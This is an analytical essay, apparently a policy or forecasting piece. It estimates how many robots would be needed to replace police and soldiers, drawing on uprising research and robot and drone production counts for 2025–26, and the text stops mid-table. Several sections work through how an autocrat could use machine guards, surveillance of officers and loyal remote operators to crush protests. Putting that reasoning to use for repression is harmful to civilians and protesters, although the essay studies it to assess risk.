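The strongest reason to expect robot arrests sooner is that many people don't resist. Ukrainian ground robots have already carried captured Russian soldiers, according to London Loves Business' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026). Somebody who has surrendered may climb onto a vehicle when told to, but if a crowd sits down in the road and refuses to move, somebody or something must lift each person. Machines may therefore be able to arrest frightened people years before they can arrest determined ones.

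Detention lasts longer and is less predictable. Even in a prison with sensors and remote locks, prisoners need food, medical care and protection from each other, and somebody has to search cells and stop fights. Guarding an empty building is much easier, because a machine only has to notice an intruder and raise the alarm. Checking everyone who enters a ministry is harder than that, because it involves handling bags and judging excuses.

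To **work indoors**, a robot must first get through doors and up stairs. The Hangzhou robots have four wheels, which suit a road junction but not a block of flats. Four-legged robots, often called robot dogs, can climb stairs. Police in Łódź, Poland, have one that enters a room first, sends back pictures and relays spoken orders from officers outside, according to enikos.gr's *Πολωνία*. It is remote-controlled, and the police say it can't replace officers' judgement.

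HuffPost Greece's *Ρομποτικοί σκύλοι στην υπηρεσία της ασφάλειας* reports that the US immigration agency ICE plans to spend $1 million to $2 million on similar robots to check buildings before its officers enter. At about $75,000 each, ICE could buy at most 26. The robots would make raids safer, but officers would still have to take people out of the building. A ruler whose machines worked only outdoors would control streets and squares but need human officers for every home, factory and university.

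### From one post to a replacement ratio

Suppose that a machine could do everything an officer does. People fill a post around the clock with about five on the payroll. For machines, the calculation is:

**machines per post = 1 ÷ (availability × working share of the day)**

Availability here means the share of machines ready at the start of a shift, and the working share is the part of the day a ready machine can spend on post before it must recharge, so charging after a shift counts only once. If 80 percent of machines are available and each can work 12 hours a day, a machine fills on average 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of a round-the-clock post. The state then needs 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 machines per post, or 2,500 for every 1,000 posts.

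Those 2.5 machines replace five people, so the replacement ratio is 2.5 ÷ 5 = 0.5 machines per person. Each machine replaces two people because it spends about 67 hours a week on post, while an officer with normal hours and leave averages about 34. The earlier invented example of a state with 50,000 enforcers assumed 2.5 machines for each enforcer, which is five times this ratio.

The result depends considerably on the number of hours. In the table, 11 hours is SUPCON's figure and 8.5 hours is the middle of Kok's range. The availability figures are assumptions.

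| Hours on post per day | Availability | Machines per post | Machines per enforcer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 80% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 80% | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 8.5 | 80% | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 8.5 | 50% | 5.6 | 1.1 |

At 80 percent availability, a machine that works six hours a day replaces one person. Today's traffic robots would each replace more than one if they could do the whole job. Breakdowns, missing parts and bad weather could push availability well below 80 percent, but limited working hours alone are unlikely to push the number of machines needed per person far above one.

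### How skill, supervisors and escorts raise the ratio

If each machine can do only part of an officer's job, the post needs more machines. For instance, if one machine has to watch the street and another has to climb stairs, the post needs five machines instead of 2.5, and the ratio rises from 0.5 to 1 machine per officer. Where officers already work in pairs, the post takes ten people, so replacing each pair on duty with two machines leaves the ratio at 0.5.

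Machines replace fewer people when humans supervise them. Supervisors also work in shifts, so staffing one supervisor's desk takes five people. If one supervisor covers ten posts, each post still needs half a person, and the machines replace 4.5 people instead of five. If one supervisor covers two posts, the machines replace only 2.5 people, and the ratio rises to one machine per person replaced, double what it would be without supervisors. A drone that needs its own pilot replaces nobody unless it does the work of several officers.

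A robot replaces fewer officers if a human has to accompany it to make arrests, because the escort's post takes as many people to staff as any other. In Hangzhou, People's Daily reported that the deputy head of a traffic squadron was directing cars on one side of a junction while the robot worked on the other. If two officers used to work there, the robot replaced one of them for part of the day.

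Putting these together gives a more general formula:

**replacement ratio = machines per post ÷ (5 − people still needed per post)**

The next table applies it to the ordinary police force of the example country, which has 150,000 officers filling 30,000 posts. All four cases assume 80 percent availability and 12 hours a day. The shares of supervisors and escorts are invented.

| Case | Machines per post | People still needed per post | Replacement ratio | Machines in total | People left |
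|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine does the whole job alone | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 75,000 | 0 |
| The same, with one supervisor for ten posts | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 75,000 | 15,000 |
| Two machines per officer, one supervisor for ten posts, escorts at a quarter of posts | 5 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 150,000 | 52,500 |
| Two machines per officer, one supervisor for five posts, escorts at half of posts | 5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 150,000 | 105,000 |

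The last two cases both need 150,000 machines, but the ratio more than doubles in the last case because the machines replace far fewer people. A high ratio can therefore mean either that a state needs many machines or that it still needs many people. The second possibility matters more to a ruler who fears that people will refuse orders. None of these totals includes the mechanics, drivers and technicians who provide support.

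Nobody sells a machine like the one in the first case. Today's police robots are closer to the last case, and many do less than it assumes. For a whole force, a ratio of between 0.5 and about 3 machines per enforcer seems reasonable, with 1.5 as a middle value if robots learn to do most of the job but still need help with arrests. The ratio could fall below 0.5 for surveillance alone, because one drone can check several places in an hour that would each need an officer on foot.

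### Why one-way drones need a separate count

The arithmetic above doesn't work for one-way drones, though they are much cheaper and easier to build than patrol robots. A patrol machine with 80 percent availability that works 12 hours a day provides about 3,500 hours on post every year until it wears out. A one-way drone provides one flight, and the post has to be filled again the next hour. A state with a million one-way drones therefore has a large stock of guided ammunition, but not enough machines to fill 400,000 posts.

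The number of one-way drones a ruler needs depends on how often they would be used, while the number of patrol machines depends on how many places need someone present. One-way drones can frighten people into staying at home even while stored in a warehouse. But a threat only works as enforcement if a person or machine can see who is disobeying, and a one-way drone can respond only by attacking. It can't ask for a name, search a bag, find out that a curfew-breaker is a nurse on her way to work, or take anyone to a cell.

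Small attack drones have made the zone near the Ukrainian front so deadly that ordinary vehicles can't bring supplies or collect the wounded, as The Kyiv Independent describes. An army can accept a strip of land where nobody dares to move, but a ruler needs people to go to work, run the trains and open the shops in the streets that the security forces control. Such drones fall short there because the job requires enforcers that can let most people pass and stop a few.

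Armed drones that return to base can be reused, so they belong with the patrol machines, but they spend much of the day charging. If a drone flies for 30 minutes and then charges for an hour, it works a third of the time, and at 80 percent availability, keeping one in the air at all times takes 3.75 drones. The drones can watch and shoot, but officers or other machines would still have to question, arrest and guard people on the ground.

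## Could a ruler get by with far fewer machines?

A ruler may not need to replace all 150,000 police in the example country, or all of the million enforcers in a contested one. A small guard of machines could protect the leadership while human police carried on as before. Machines could also watch those police and report anyone who disobeyed. A few closely supervised operators could run many robots from a distance. Or the ruler could take over robots that already work in warehouses and shops instead of using police robots. If any of these worked, the wait could be much shorter than if machines had to replace everyone.

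### What has decided past uprisings

Bellin argues in *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* that the fate of every regime facing serious protest in the 2011 Arab uprisings depended on whether the army would shoot. A crowd of tens of thousands usually overwhelms the police, so the ruler has to call in soldiers. Tunisia's and Egypt's generals had enough tanks and men but chose not to fire, and both presidents fell. Bahrain's army, with Saudi help, fired, and the king stayed. Libya's army split, and civil war followed.

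Bellin argues that the difference arose partly because soldiers find it harder to shoot large numbers of peaceful people who resemble them. It also depended on the officers' ties to the regime. Generals who rose on merit can picture a career without the ruler. Generals who are the ruler's relatives, belong to his sect or share in his businesses expect to fall with him, so they are readier to order soldiers to shoot. Those soldiers have less to lose and may desert.

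*Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) compares 40 crises between 1946 and 2014 in which mostly peaceful crowds demanded a dictator's departure and the police could not contain them. The army used large-scale violence in 19 cases, held back or sided with the protesters in 15, and staged a coup in six. By its list, the dictator was still in office a year later in seven of the 19 cases where the army obeyed and in two of the other 21.

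An obedient army helped a great deal, but 12 of the 19 dictators who had one still fell, most often because their own allies turned against them. In Poland in 1970, the army and police crushed a shipyard workers' revolt, but other members of the Politburo still forced out the party leader, Władysław Gomułka. Obedient machines would have saved him only if he had been willing to use them against the Politburo.

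A much larger dataset, covering 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, points the same way. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth report that large-scale defections by security forces made nonviolent campaigns 46 times likelier to succeed but had no significant effect on violent ones. The 46 is a ratio of the odds of success against failure. It can't be a ratio of probabilities, because 53 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded and about half of those successes came without large-scale defections. An E-International Relations review of their later book of the same title reports that defections raised the probability of success by 60 percent. Stephan and Chenoweth also warn that their data can't establish causes because they don't track the order of events. Some soldiers may have deserted rulers who were already losing.

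The successes without defections matter here because civil servants, business owners and party colleagues can also abandon a ruler, and no number of police machines can replace them.

These studies cover only cases where people are already in the streets. Greitens points out in *Dictators and their Secret Police* that this leaves out rulers whose police found and stopped their opponents earlier. Shortcuts that help a ruler avoid a crisis may therefore be more useful than the studies suggest.

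### A machine guard for the leadership

Rulers have long kept separate forces for their own protection. Arab dictators usually split their armed forces into rival units that competed for resources and influence (Barany 2011). Greitens argues that this creates a dilemma, because protection against a coup calls for several rival forces drawn from a narrow, trusted group, while controlling popular unrest calls for a single force that recruits widely. A narrowly recruited force gathers poorer intelligence about the population, so it can't pick out organisers early, and its members have reasons to escalate violence. A widely recruited force can rely more on surveillance and kill fewer people.

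Machines would remove the risk that the commander of a human guard turns against the person it protects. Niger's ruler, General Abdourahamane Tiani, had commanded the presidential guard for twelve years when he deposed President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023, according to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026). Tiani could not have used a guard that obeyed only Bazoum to depose him.

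Niger also offers a recent example of how much a small loyal force can do. On the last weekend of August 2026, young soldiers took hostages at an air base in the capital, Niamey, and fired near the presidential palace. Analysts thought the fighting could have gone either way until Russia's Africa Corps, a paramilitary force under the defence ministry, came to the presidential guard's aid, according to Boston 25 News' *Russia cements its role as Africa junta protector*. The corps has an estimated 1,700 to 2,000 men across Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso. Machines, like the Russians, would not share the mutineers' grievances.

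Outside Niamey, Tiani is doing worse. His guard gets the best equipment and the safest postings, while regular units near the borders lose men to jihadist groups. Most accounts trace the mutiny to the anger of those front-line soldiers, according to allAfrica. Some of them came from the worst-hit areas in the south and west and were seeking support from troops outside the city, a European diplomat said in AP's *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta*. Favouring the guard had helped cause the revolt that the guard had to put down. Tiani has kept the capital for three years, but he still needs ordinary soldiers to hold the rest of the country, and they could march on Niamey. A ruler guarded by machines would be in much the same position, though a large enough machine guard could make marching on the capital look hopeless.

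A guard is less useful against a peaceful national movement, and its violence can make matters worse. In Tunisia in January 2011, snipers from an elite unit obeyed orders and killed 21 protesters in Kasserine and Thala within five days. President Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali fled within a week of the first shootings. According to the Middle East Institute, mass defections among the security forces came only after such attempts to crush the uprising. This sequence doesn't prove that the killings caused the defections, but it fits Bellin's account of how massacres affect an army. Machines could kill without hesitation, but the human police and soldiers who saw the killings could still refuse to work.

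By Greitens's figures, the Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret police, had about one member for every 2,000 inhabitants around 1940. That would be 25,000 in the example country, which happens to equal the core force assumed earlier. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had one for every 5,090, or about 9,800 in the example country, while East Germany's Stasi had one full-time officer for every 166, or about 300,000. So a small central force can be enough for a brutal dictatorship, but the Gestapo and Saddam's agencies had ordinary police, party members and armies to do most of the patrolling, guarding and fighting. A machine guard would need the same human support, because it couldn't run the prisons, search homes or patrol distant towns.

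### Machines that watch the remaining enforcers

The ruler could also keep the human police and make it riskier for them to disobey, which would take hardly any robots. Phones track where officers are, body cameras record what they do, and software could search their messages for signs of dissent. This monitoring would expose a militiaman who stayed at home, as many did in Leipzig, or a policeman who let marchers through a side street.

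Some evidence suggests that the threat of punishment matters. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer studied the protests in Burma in 1988, Sudan in 1985 and East Germany in 1989 for a project at the German research institute GIGA. In the project summary, they attribute the fall of the dictators partly to their failure to promise military leaders credible rewards, and partly to their failure to threaten severe enough punishment for defecting. Surveillance could make such threats more believable, because officers would expect the ruler to find out.

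Somebody still has to carry out the punishment. Suppose it takes four loyal officers to arrest one who refuses. If 5 percent of the 30,000 officers on duty refuse, the ruler needs 6,000 of the others to arrest them all at once. If 20 percent refuse, it takes all the others, and nobody is left to face the crowd. The four-to-one ratio is invented, but at any ratio there is a point beyond which the ruler can no longer punish everyone who refuses. The half-empty militia companies in Leipzig were far past that point at four to one.

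The ruler can punish people later, by stopping their pay or prosecuting them, but only if he is still in power. Officers who expect him to fall within days have little reason to fear a recording, and they may worry more about how a new government would judge it. Surveillance therefore helps a ruler more when he looks secure than in a crisis, when he needs it most.

Refusals by commanders are a different problem. Croissant and colleagues distinguish desertion by individual soldiers from defection, which military leaders decide on for the whole institution. A system that monitored General Zaman's meeting in Bangladesh might have given Hasina a few hours' warning. She could have dismissed him, but she would then have needed another general whom the troops would obey. Surveillance is probably more effective against secret plots, because plotters have to find each other and talk before they can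 act.

AI surveillance of the security forces would also help most in regimes where the generals are already tied to the ruler. Bellin says the main limit on such generals is the risk that their troops will desert. In Syria, a significant number of soldiers deserted after Bashar al-Assad sent elite units against protesters in 2011, and a system that tracked every soldier's phone could have made deserting more dangerous. But dictators could already watch their forces closely without AI. At the Stasi's density of one officer or informant for every 67 people, watching 150,000 police would take about 2,200 people, so a shortage of watchers probably wasn't what limited earlier rulers.

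### A few operators at a distance

Heather Roff argued on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva that authoritarian rulers would have strong reasons to use autonomous weapons at home. A ruler normally has to use money and status to keep a "winning coalition" of supporters content, a term she takes from the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors. Autonomous weapons need neither, and a ruler who had them could frighten the coalition instead of rewarding it.

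A reader replied that fully autonomous weapons were not necessary for this. Even if riot-control robots needed a lot of human supervision, there could still be fewer operators than riot police, and digital records would let the ruler supervise them more closely. The operators would also be less ready to sacrifice themselves in combat. They could work unarmed in a few buildings, where a handful of armed loyalists could manage many of them.

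A ruler could need to keep far fewer people loyal if each operator covered several posts. Suppose, using invented ratios, that one operator covers ten posts, each building holds 100 desks, and ten armed guards are always on duty in each building. The 15,000 supervisors counted earlier for the ordinary police would then work in shifts at 3,000 desks in 30 buildings, protected by 1,500 guards. The state would need 16,500 people instead of 150,000, and only the guards would carry weapons. If every post needs its own operator, as is the case for many of today's drones and robots, there are still 150,000 people to keep loyal, although they no longer have guns.

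Remote operators do not reduce the number of machines, because the 30,000 posts take at least 75,000 robots whether software or people steer them. Operators would let the ruler use robots before the software is ready, since people can supply the judgement that AI lacks, but they can't give a robot better hands. Escorts at a quarter of the posts would add another 37,500 people, all of them in the street and most of them probably armed.

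Operators can still refuse, but they are unlikely to see a neighbour in the crowd, especially if the ruler assigns them to distant cities. Quiet refusal is also harder for them than for a soldier, who can fire over people's heads and claim that he missed, because supervisors can replay every movement. But open refusal does more damage, because each operator who walks out leaves ten posts without control. Operators who share a building can also talk to each other, and an opponent can stop the whole force by besieging 30 buildings or cutting their connections.

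A small number of operators would be easier to select for loyalty. Bellin notes that ordinary soldiers are easier to keep loyal when they share an ethnic or sectarian identity with those in charge. A ruler from a small minority could find 15,000 trustworthy operators within it more easily than 150,000 police. The operators could even be foreigners working from another country, which would give the ruler the kind of help Tiani got from the Russians, without any troops on the ground.

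The reader's reply adds that robots might put down protests without creating powerful symbols, since police who are not in danger have less reason to shoot and can use nonlethal force more often. Stephan and Chenoweth use the term backfire for violence against peaceful people that loses a regime supporters at home and abroad. In 1991, a British filmmaker recorded Indonesian troops killing more than 200 people at a funeral procession in Dili, East Timor, and the footage became a turning point for the independence movement. A force that shot nobody would not give its opponents such footage. But there is no case yet to test this on. The ruler would have to order restraint, and footage of robots dragging students out of a square might anger people just as much.

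### Civilian robots with new software

RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, describes the most ambitious shortcut, which is to repurpose civilian robots. Its *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026) argues that a humanoid learns a new job through a software update, so a robot that stocks a warehouse today could do perimeter security, surveillance, logistics or combat support tomorrow. An economy with millions or tens of millions of robots would therefore have a reserve larger than any army in history. RethinkX concedes that combat would still require weapons, tougher machines and secure command systems, and that by "army" it means the capacity for one.

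Arrest is missing from the list of jobs. An update can only install skills that somebody has already developed, and nobody has yet developed that one. Once a humanoid can do it, copying the skill to a million others may be quick, provided that their bodies are suitable. Many civilian robots would fail that test:

| Civilian robot | Police work its body allows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arm fixed to the floor | None outside the factory | Any way to move |
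| Wheeled warehouse carrier | Moving supplies and barriers on flat ground | Arms, and a way up stairs |
| Quadruped for inspecting sites | Patrolling, climbing stairs, carrying a camera or a gun | Hands |
| Small humanoid for shows and shops | Standing at a door, filming, giving orders | Weight, strength and battery life |
| Full-size humanoid for physical work | Guarding, carrying, opening doors | Reliable touch and balance against resistance |

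Four-legged robots are the best evidence for RethinkX's case. The US Marine Corps has tested them with remote weapon systems and an anti-tank rocket launcher, and China's army showed one with a rifle during a 2024 exercise in Cambodia. Several armies have modified Unitree's commercial models, and the company says it did not authorise this. These conversions involved fitting equipment to particular machines as well as changing software, and the resulting robots can watch and shoot. A ruler could use them if soldiers refused to do those jobs, but would still have nobody to arrest people if the police stopped working.

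The owners and makers of the robots could also get in the way. Private firms own most civilian robots, and the manufacturer usually controls the updates. A ruler would need the company's engineers to cooperate, and they can refuse too. If the maker is foreign, its government might forbid the update, or use an update of its own to switch the machines off. Davidson and colleagues describe how a group with far better AI for hacking than anyone else could instead find weaknesses in many systems at once, disable some robots and take control of others. They are writing about military robots, but civilian ones are probably less well protected.

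Robots taken for enforcement would no longer do their civilian jobs. If the example country had two million capable humanoids, ordinary policing would take 75,000, or under 4 percent of them, with little effect on the economy. Contested territory would take 500,000, or a quarter. During a general strike, the ruler would want the same machines to run the ports and bakeries. No country has anywhere near two million capable humanoids, so for now RethinkX's argument applies to an economy that does not yet exist. In that economy, most of the time needed to replace enforcers would go to building up the civilian robot workforce, and the rest to teaching and equipping the robots for enforcement.

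### Which targets the shortcuts point to

The table uses the earlier range of 2.5 to five machines per post. It counts only ground robots and leaves out the technicians, who can also refuse.

| Shortcut | Target | Robots needed | People who can still refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine guard | Core, 25,000 enforcers | 12,500 to 25,000 | 150,000 police, and the army |
| Watching the enforcers | None, or the core as a force to punish refusal | 0 to 25,000 | The same people, under more pressure |
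| Remote operators | Ordinary policing, 150,000 | 75,000 to 150,000 | 16,500 to 54,000, and the army |
| Converted civilian robots today | Part of the core: guarding and watching | Up to 25,000 | Police, army, robot makers |
| Converted robots in a robot-run economy | Ordinary policing or contested territory, up to 1,000,000 | 75,000 to 1,000,000 | Robot makers, and escorts if arrests still need them |

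A ruler could combine the guard with surveillance of the police, which looks like the most plausible shortcut for the next few years. It takes a sixth of the machines needed to replace the police fully, or about two and a half fewer doublings of output. It might well be enough against a palace coup or a mutiny like the one in Niamey. It would help much less against a movement like Bangladesh's, where the ruler needed thousands of arrests and a curfew in every city, and the people who could have carried them out had stopped obeying. To suppress a movement like that, a ruler would still need enough machines to replace the ordinary police force. If the guard responded with massacres, the country could become contested territory, which would take a million enforcers to control.

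## How many robots and drones are built today?

Guarding the leadership with robots would take 12,500 to 25,000 ground robots, and replacing the example country's ordinary police would take at least 75,000. Factories built hundreds of times as many robots in 2025, but nearly all were vacuum cleaners, small drones or fixed robot arms in factories.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, gives the broadest estimate. The table compares it with figures from the International Federation of Robotics, the robot industry's umbrella body, and Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm that tracks humanoids. The federation's count of factory robots comes from *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), and its count of service robots, which work outside manufacturing, comes from *Global Sales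 of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported Counterpoint's latest figures in December.

| Machine | Number | Period | Source | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 2025 | Denain and Rivière | Estimated production |
| Humanoids | over 38,000 | January to September 2026 | Counterpoint's data in IT之家 | Shipments |
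| Full-size humanoids | about 7,000 | 2025 | International Federation of Robotics | Sales for professional use |
| Quadrupeds | about 81,000 | 2025 | Denain and Rivière | Estimated production |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 2025 | Denain and Rivière | Estimated production |
| Industrial robots | over 600,000 | 2025 | International Federation of Robotics | New installations in factories |
| Industrial robots | 5 million | 2025 | International Federation of Robotics | Stock in operation |
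| Professional service robots | almost 250,000 | 2025 | International Federation of Robotics | Sales by a sample of makers |
| Consumer robots | almost 34.2 million | 2025 | International Federation of Robotics | Sales by a sample of makers |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 2025 | Denain and Rivière | Estimated production, mostly vacuum cleaners |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2025 | Denain and Rivière | Estimated production |

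Several rows describe the same machines, so adding them up would count many robots twice. Only the figure of 5 million industrial robots is a total at one point in time. The other numbers are output, sales or installations over a period.

### Why factory arms can't do police work

Industrial robots are by far the largest group of strong, capable machines in the table. Most are jointed arms that weld car bodies, move parts or load other machines. An arm is usually bolted to the floor and runs on mains power, so it can't go out on the street or climb stairs. It can work without much judgement because each part arrives in the same place and position, unlike people in a crowd.

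Many factories also keep people behind a fence while an arm is moving, because a fast, heavy arm could kill someone without detecting them. Makers sell lighter arms that can work beside people, and some firms mount them on wheeled platforms. These arms are safe largely because they limit their force or stop when they touch someone, so they would be useless for holding a suspect who is pulling away.

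The federation's figures show how robots that last for years build up into a large stock. The number in use grew by 9 percent in 2025, or about 410,000, to reach 5 million. Factories installed about 600,000 robots that year, so about 190,000 went out of service, roughly 4 percent of those working at the start. The stock now equals more than eight years of installations at the 2025 rate. If patrol robots lasted as long as factory robots, a modest factory could eventually supply a large force. But they may not, because they would work outdoors on legs or wheels and some people would try to break them.

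Factory arms matter to a ruler mostly because they can build other robots. China installed 354,000 factory arms in 2025, 59 percent of the world total. The United States came second with almost 38,500.

### Vacuum cleaners, delivery robots and robot dogs

Almost all the wheeled robots clean floors in people's homes. They have sensors, batteries and simple navigation, but they are too small to use force against a person.

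Professional service robots are closer to what a police force would want. Of the nearly 250,000 sold in 2025, about 117,500 moved goods. The next largest group worked in hospitality and included robots that guide visitors and give information, which is similar to what the Hangzhou traffic robots do. These figures come from 238 suppliers, and the International Federation of Robotics does not scale them up to the whole industry. It also strongly discourages comparing its yearly reports, because the sample changes.

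I-Connect007's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* reports that the makers in the federation's sample sold 3,100 robots for search and rescue or security in 2024. Three in four, or about 2,300, were for security. At that rate it would take more than 30 years to supply the 75,000 robots that ordinary policing would need in the example country, even if none wore out.

The sample probably misses many security robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that makers built about 81,000 quadruped robots in 2025 and say that inspection, security and surveillance drive the demand. They don't give the share for each use, but if only a tenth went to security, that would be 8,100 robots, more than three times the federation's number for 2024.

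Quadrupeds are the mass-produced machines best suited to patrol. One year's output slightly exceeds the number of robots the example country would need for ordinary policing, so their lack of hands is a bigger obstacle than the number being built.

The total also mixes very different machines. Unitree makes about 40 percent of all quadrupeds, and Chinese makers have cut prices to over 90 percent below those of the American firm Boston Dynamics. An entry-level model now costs about $1,600. ICE plans to buy robot dogs at about $75,000 each, more than 45 times as much. Part of the difference is the maker's profit, but police also pay for a machine that can carry equipment, survive rain and falls, and work a full shift. Nobody seems to publish how many of the 81,000 can do all that.

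### Why counts of humanoids differ

Estimates of how many humanoids were sold in 2025 range from about 7,000 to about 18,000. The three largest are fairly close. Denain and Rivière estimate about 16,000. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 in 2026, which it describes as growth of 210 percent, and this also implies about 16,000 for 2025. A Xinhua report cited by Global Times (2026) says Chinese makers shipped 14,400, about eight in ten of the world total, which implies a total of about 18,000. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three estimates probably rely partly on what the same few companies say they shipped.

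The federation's count of 7,000 is lower because it includes only humanoids taller than 140 centimetres and leaves out those meant for research or entertainment. It also leaves out consumer and military humanoids, according to TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026). The height limit alone excludes some of the most popular models, including Unitree's main product, the G1, which is about 1.3 metres tall.

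For police work, the lower number, 7,000, is the better guide, because an adult could push over a child-sized robot or carry it off. But fewer than 7,000 were ready for work. TechCentral.ie reports that companies and research institutes bought many of the humanoids sold in 2025 to collect training data for AI models, so those robots did nothing productive. Carmakers were testing a few at a time, or sometimes dozens.

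### Humanoids in 2026

Output has risen quickly since then. Counterpoint counted over 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and over 16,000 more in the third quarter. *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), a report in the Russian business newspaper Ведомости, puts the nine-month total at over 38,000.

Counterpoint's forecast for the year now looks low. Makers would need to ship only 12,000 in the last quarter to reach 50,000, and if they matched the third quarter, the year's total would be about 54,000. Bank of America's forecast of around 90,000, which TechCentral.ie reports, is very unlikely to come true because makers would have to ship 52,000 in the last quarter.

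A rival research firm, Smart Analytics Global, counts fewer. It put shipments in the first half at roughly 19,100, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), which took the numbers from Bloomberg. Neither firm has explained the difference, but their figures for individual makers help to narrow it down:

| Maker | Counterpoint, first half of 2026 | Smart Analytics Global, first half of 2026 | How much lower |
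|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 9,700 | 8,400 | 13% |
| Unitree | over 7,000 | 5,900 | about 16% |
| All others | about 5,800 | about 4,800 | about 17% |
| Total | about 22,500 | about 19,100 | about 15% |

Dividing AgiBot's 9,700 robots by its 43.1 percent market share gives the total of about 22,500. The figures for all other makers are the remainder.

Smart Analytics Global's count is lower than Counterpoint's by a similar proportion in each row, most likely because the two firms count a robot at different moments, for example when it leaves the factory or when a customer accepts it. Missing some small makers would not explain the gap, because the two firms would then agree about AgiBot and Unitree. A height limit like the federation's would have excluded most of Unitree's sales. Counterpoint appears to include humanoids on wheels, but leaving those out would reduce AgiBot's number much more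 than Unitree's, because AgiBot sells a wheeled series. The two firms agree on growth, with both showing shipments rising almost fourfold in a year.

AgiBot's statements fit Counterpoint's number a little better. The company said it had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to Global Times. Counterpoint's figures give it about 14,300 for the first nine months of 2026, which leaves 5,700 for all earlier years. That is close to the total AgiBot had announced in December 2025, when it built its 5,000th robot. With Smart Analytics Global's number for the first half, about 7,000 would have to come from earlier years or still be in a warehouse, which is also possible. AgiBot also says it shipped 9,700 in the first half, but it cites Counterpoint for that number, so the claim is not an independent check.

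### Who buys humanoids

More than 60 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment and performance or to research and data production, according to Counterpoint Research. A robot in data production repeats tasks, usually with a person guiding it, so that developers can train software on the recordings. About 19 percent, or about 4,200 robots, went to service and guidance, such as greeting customers and working in unstaffed pharmacies. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent, for a combined total of about 4,000 robots.

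Smart Analytics Global's founder, Linda Sui, says that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 percent of shipments, up from about 50 percent a year earlier. Both statements can be true if she counts shows as commercial. Counterpoint notes that companies in China rent out AgiBot's small X2 for performances. Those companies are commercial customers even if the robots only dance. However these robots are classified, entertaining visitors shows very little about whether they could work as guards.

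This changed little in the third quarter. Shipments were about 5,000 higher than in an average quarter of the first half, and more than half of the increase came from UBTECH, a Chinese maker whose share rose from 4.4 to 19.8 percent. IT之家 attributes the rise to a new series of lifelike robots for reception desks, guided tours and exhibitions. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Most projects in factories and warehouses are still trials.

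Counterpoint has no category for police or security robots. Its service category may include some of the traffic robots, but the nearly 50 that SUPCON has placed in Chinese cities would be about 1% of the humanoids sold for service in those six months.

### Toyota's 400,000 robots

Some newspapers misreported a Toyota order. Ведомости, for example, reported that Toyota would introduce 400,000 humanoid robots at its plants around the world, which is more than ten times as many as all makers shipped in the first nine months of 2026.

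Toyota is considering using about 400,000 robots at its own plants, at other companies in its group and at its suppliers, according to Мінфін's *400 тисяч роботів на заводах Toyota* (2026), which cites Reuters. Most of them would be conventional robots that replace old equipment, automate logistics or expand production, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026). Toyota has estimated the cost at about $6.4 billion a year from 2028, but it has not approved a budget or said how many years the spending would last.

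Toyota's own humanoid, ELEY, weighs about 50 kilograms, moves on wheels and has two-fingered grippers. It learned to fold T-shirts for an investor demonstration after about 1,500 repetitions over two weeks. The 400,000 figure is therefore an estimate of what Toyota's factories may need, and adding it to forecasts of humanoid output would be a mistake.

Makers' own targets should be read with similar care. UBTECH has raised its 2026 shipment target for the Walker S, its robot for car and electronics factories, to 5,000 from an earlier range of 2,000 to 3,000. It may well meet the new target, but the robots will count as output only when they ship.

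### China's share

China makes nearly all the world's humanoids. Its share was eight in ten in one count for 2025 and more than 97 percent in Smart Analytics Global's count for the first half of 2026, but these are different counts, so the share may not have risen that much. If the second figure is right, makers outside China, including Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics, shipped fewer than 600 humanoids in total in those six months. The five largest makers in Counterpoint's count for the same period are all Chinese and account for 86 percent of shipments.

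A ruler outside China therefore depends on Chinese companies for supply, and on a Chinese government that can stop exports. At the 2026 pace, the example country would need to buy every humanoid robot built worldwide for about a year and a half to get 75,000. It would compete for them with theme parks, laboratories and China's own police, and most of the robots it bought would be too small for the work.

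China can direct its own factories, but it has 28 times as many people as the example country. At the median rate of 300 police per 100,000 inhabitants, it would have about 4.2 million officers to replace. That would take about 2.1 million robots, even if each one could do the whole job of two officers. Building that many humanoids would take about 40 years at the 2026 pace, though nobody expects that pace to stay the same.

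### Military drones

Drones are the only armed machines that factories already build by the million. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025. Chinese companies probably made most of them, since one Chinese company, DJI, dominates the market for camera drones. Over 2 million were first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a camera on the drone. In Ukraine, both armies mainly attach explosives to them and fly them into targets.

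Statements about military output often mix up capacity (what factories could build if somebody paid for it), contracts (what a government has ordered) and deliveries (what soldiers have received). In October 2024, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine could build 4 million drones a year and had contracts for 1.5 million. According to the defence ministry, somewhat more than a million had reached the troops by December. Quoting capacity as Ukraine's output that year would have overstated deliveries more than threefold.

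| Country | Number of drones | What kind of number it is |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2024 | 4 million a year | Capacity |
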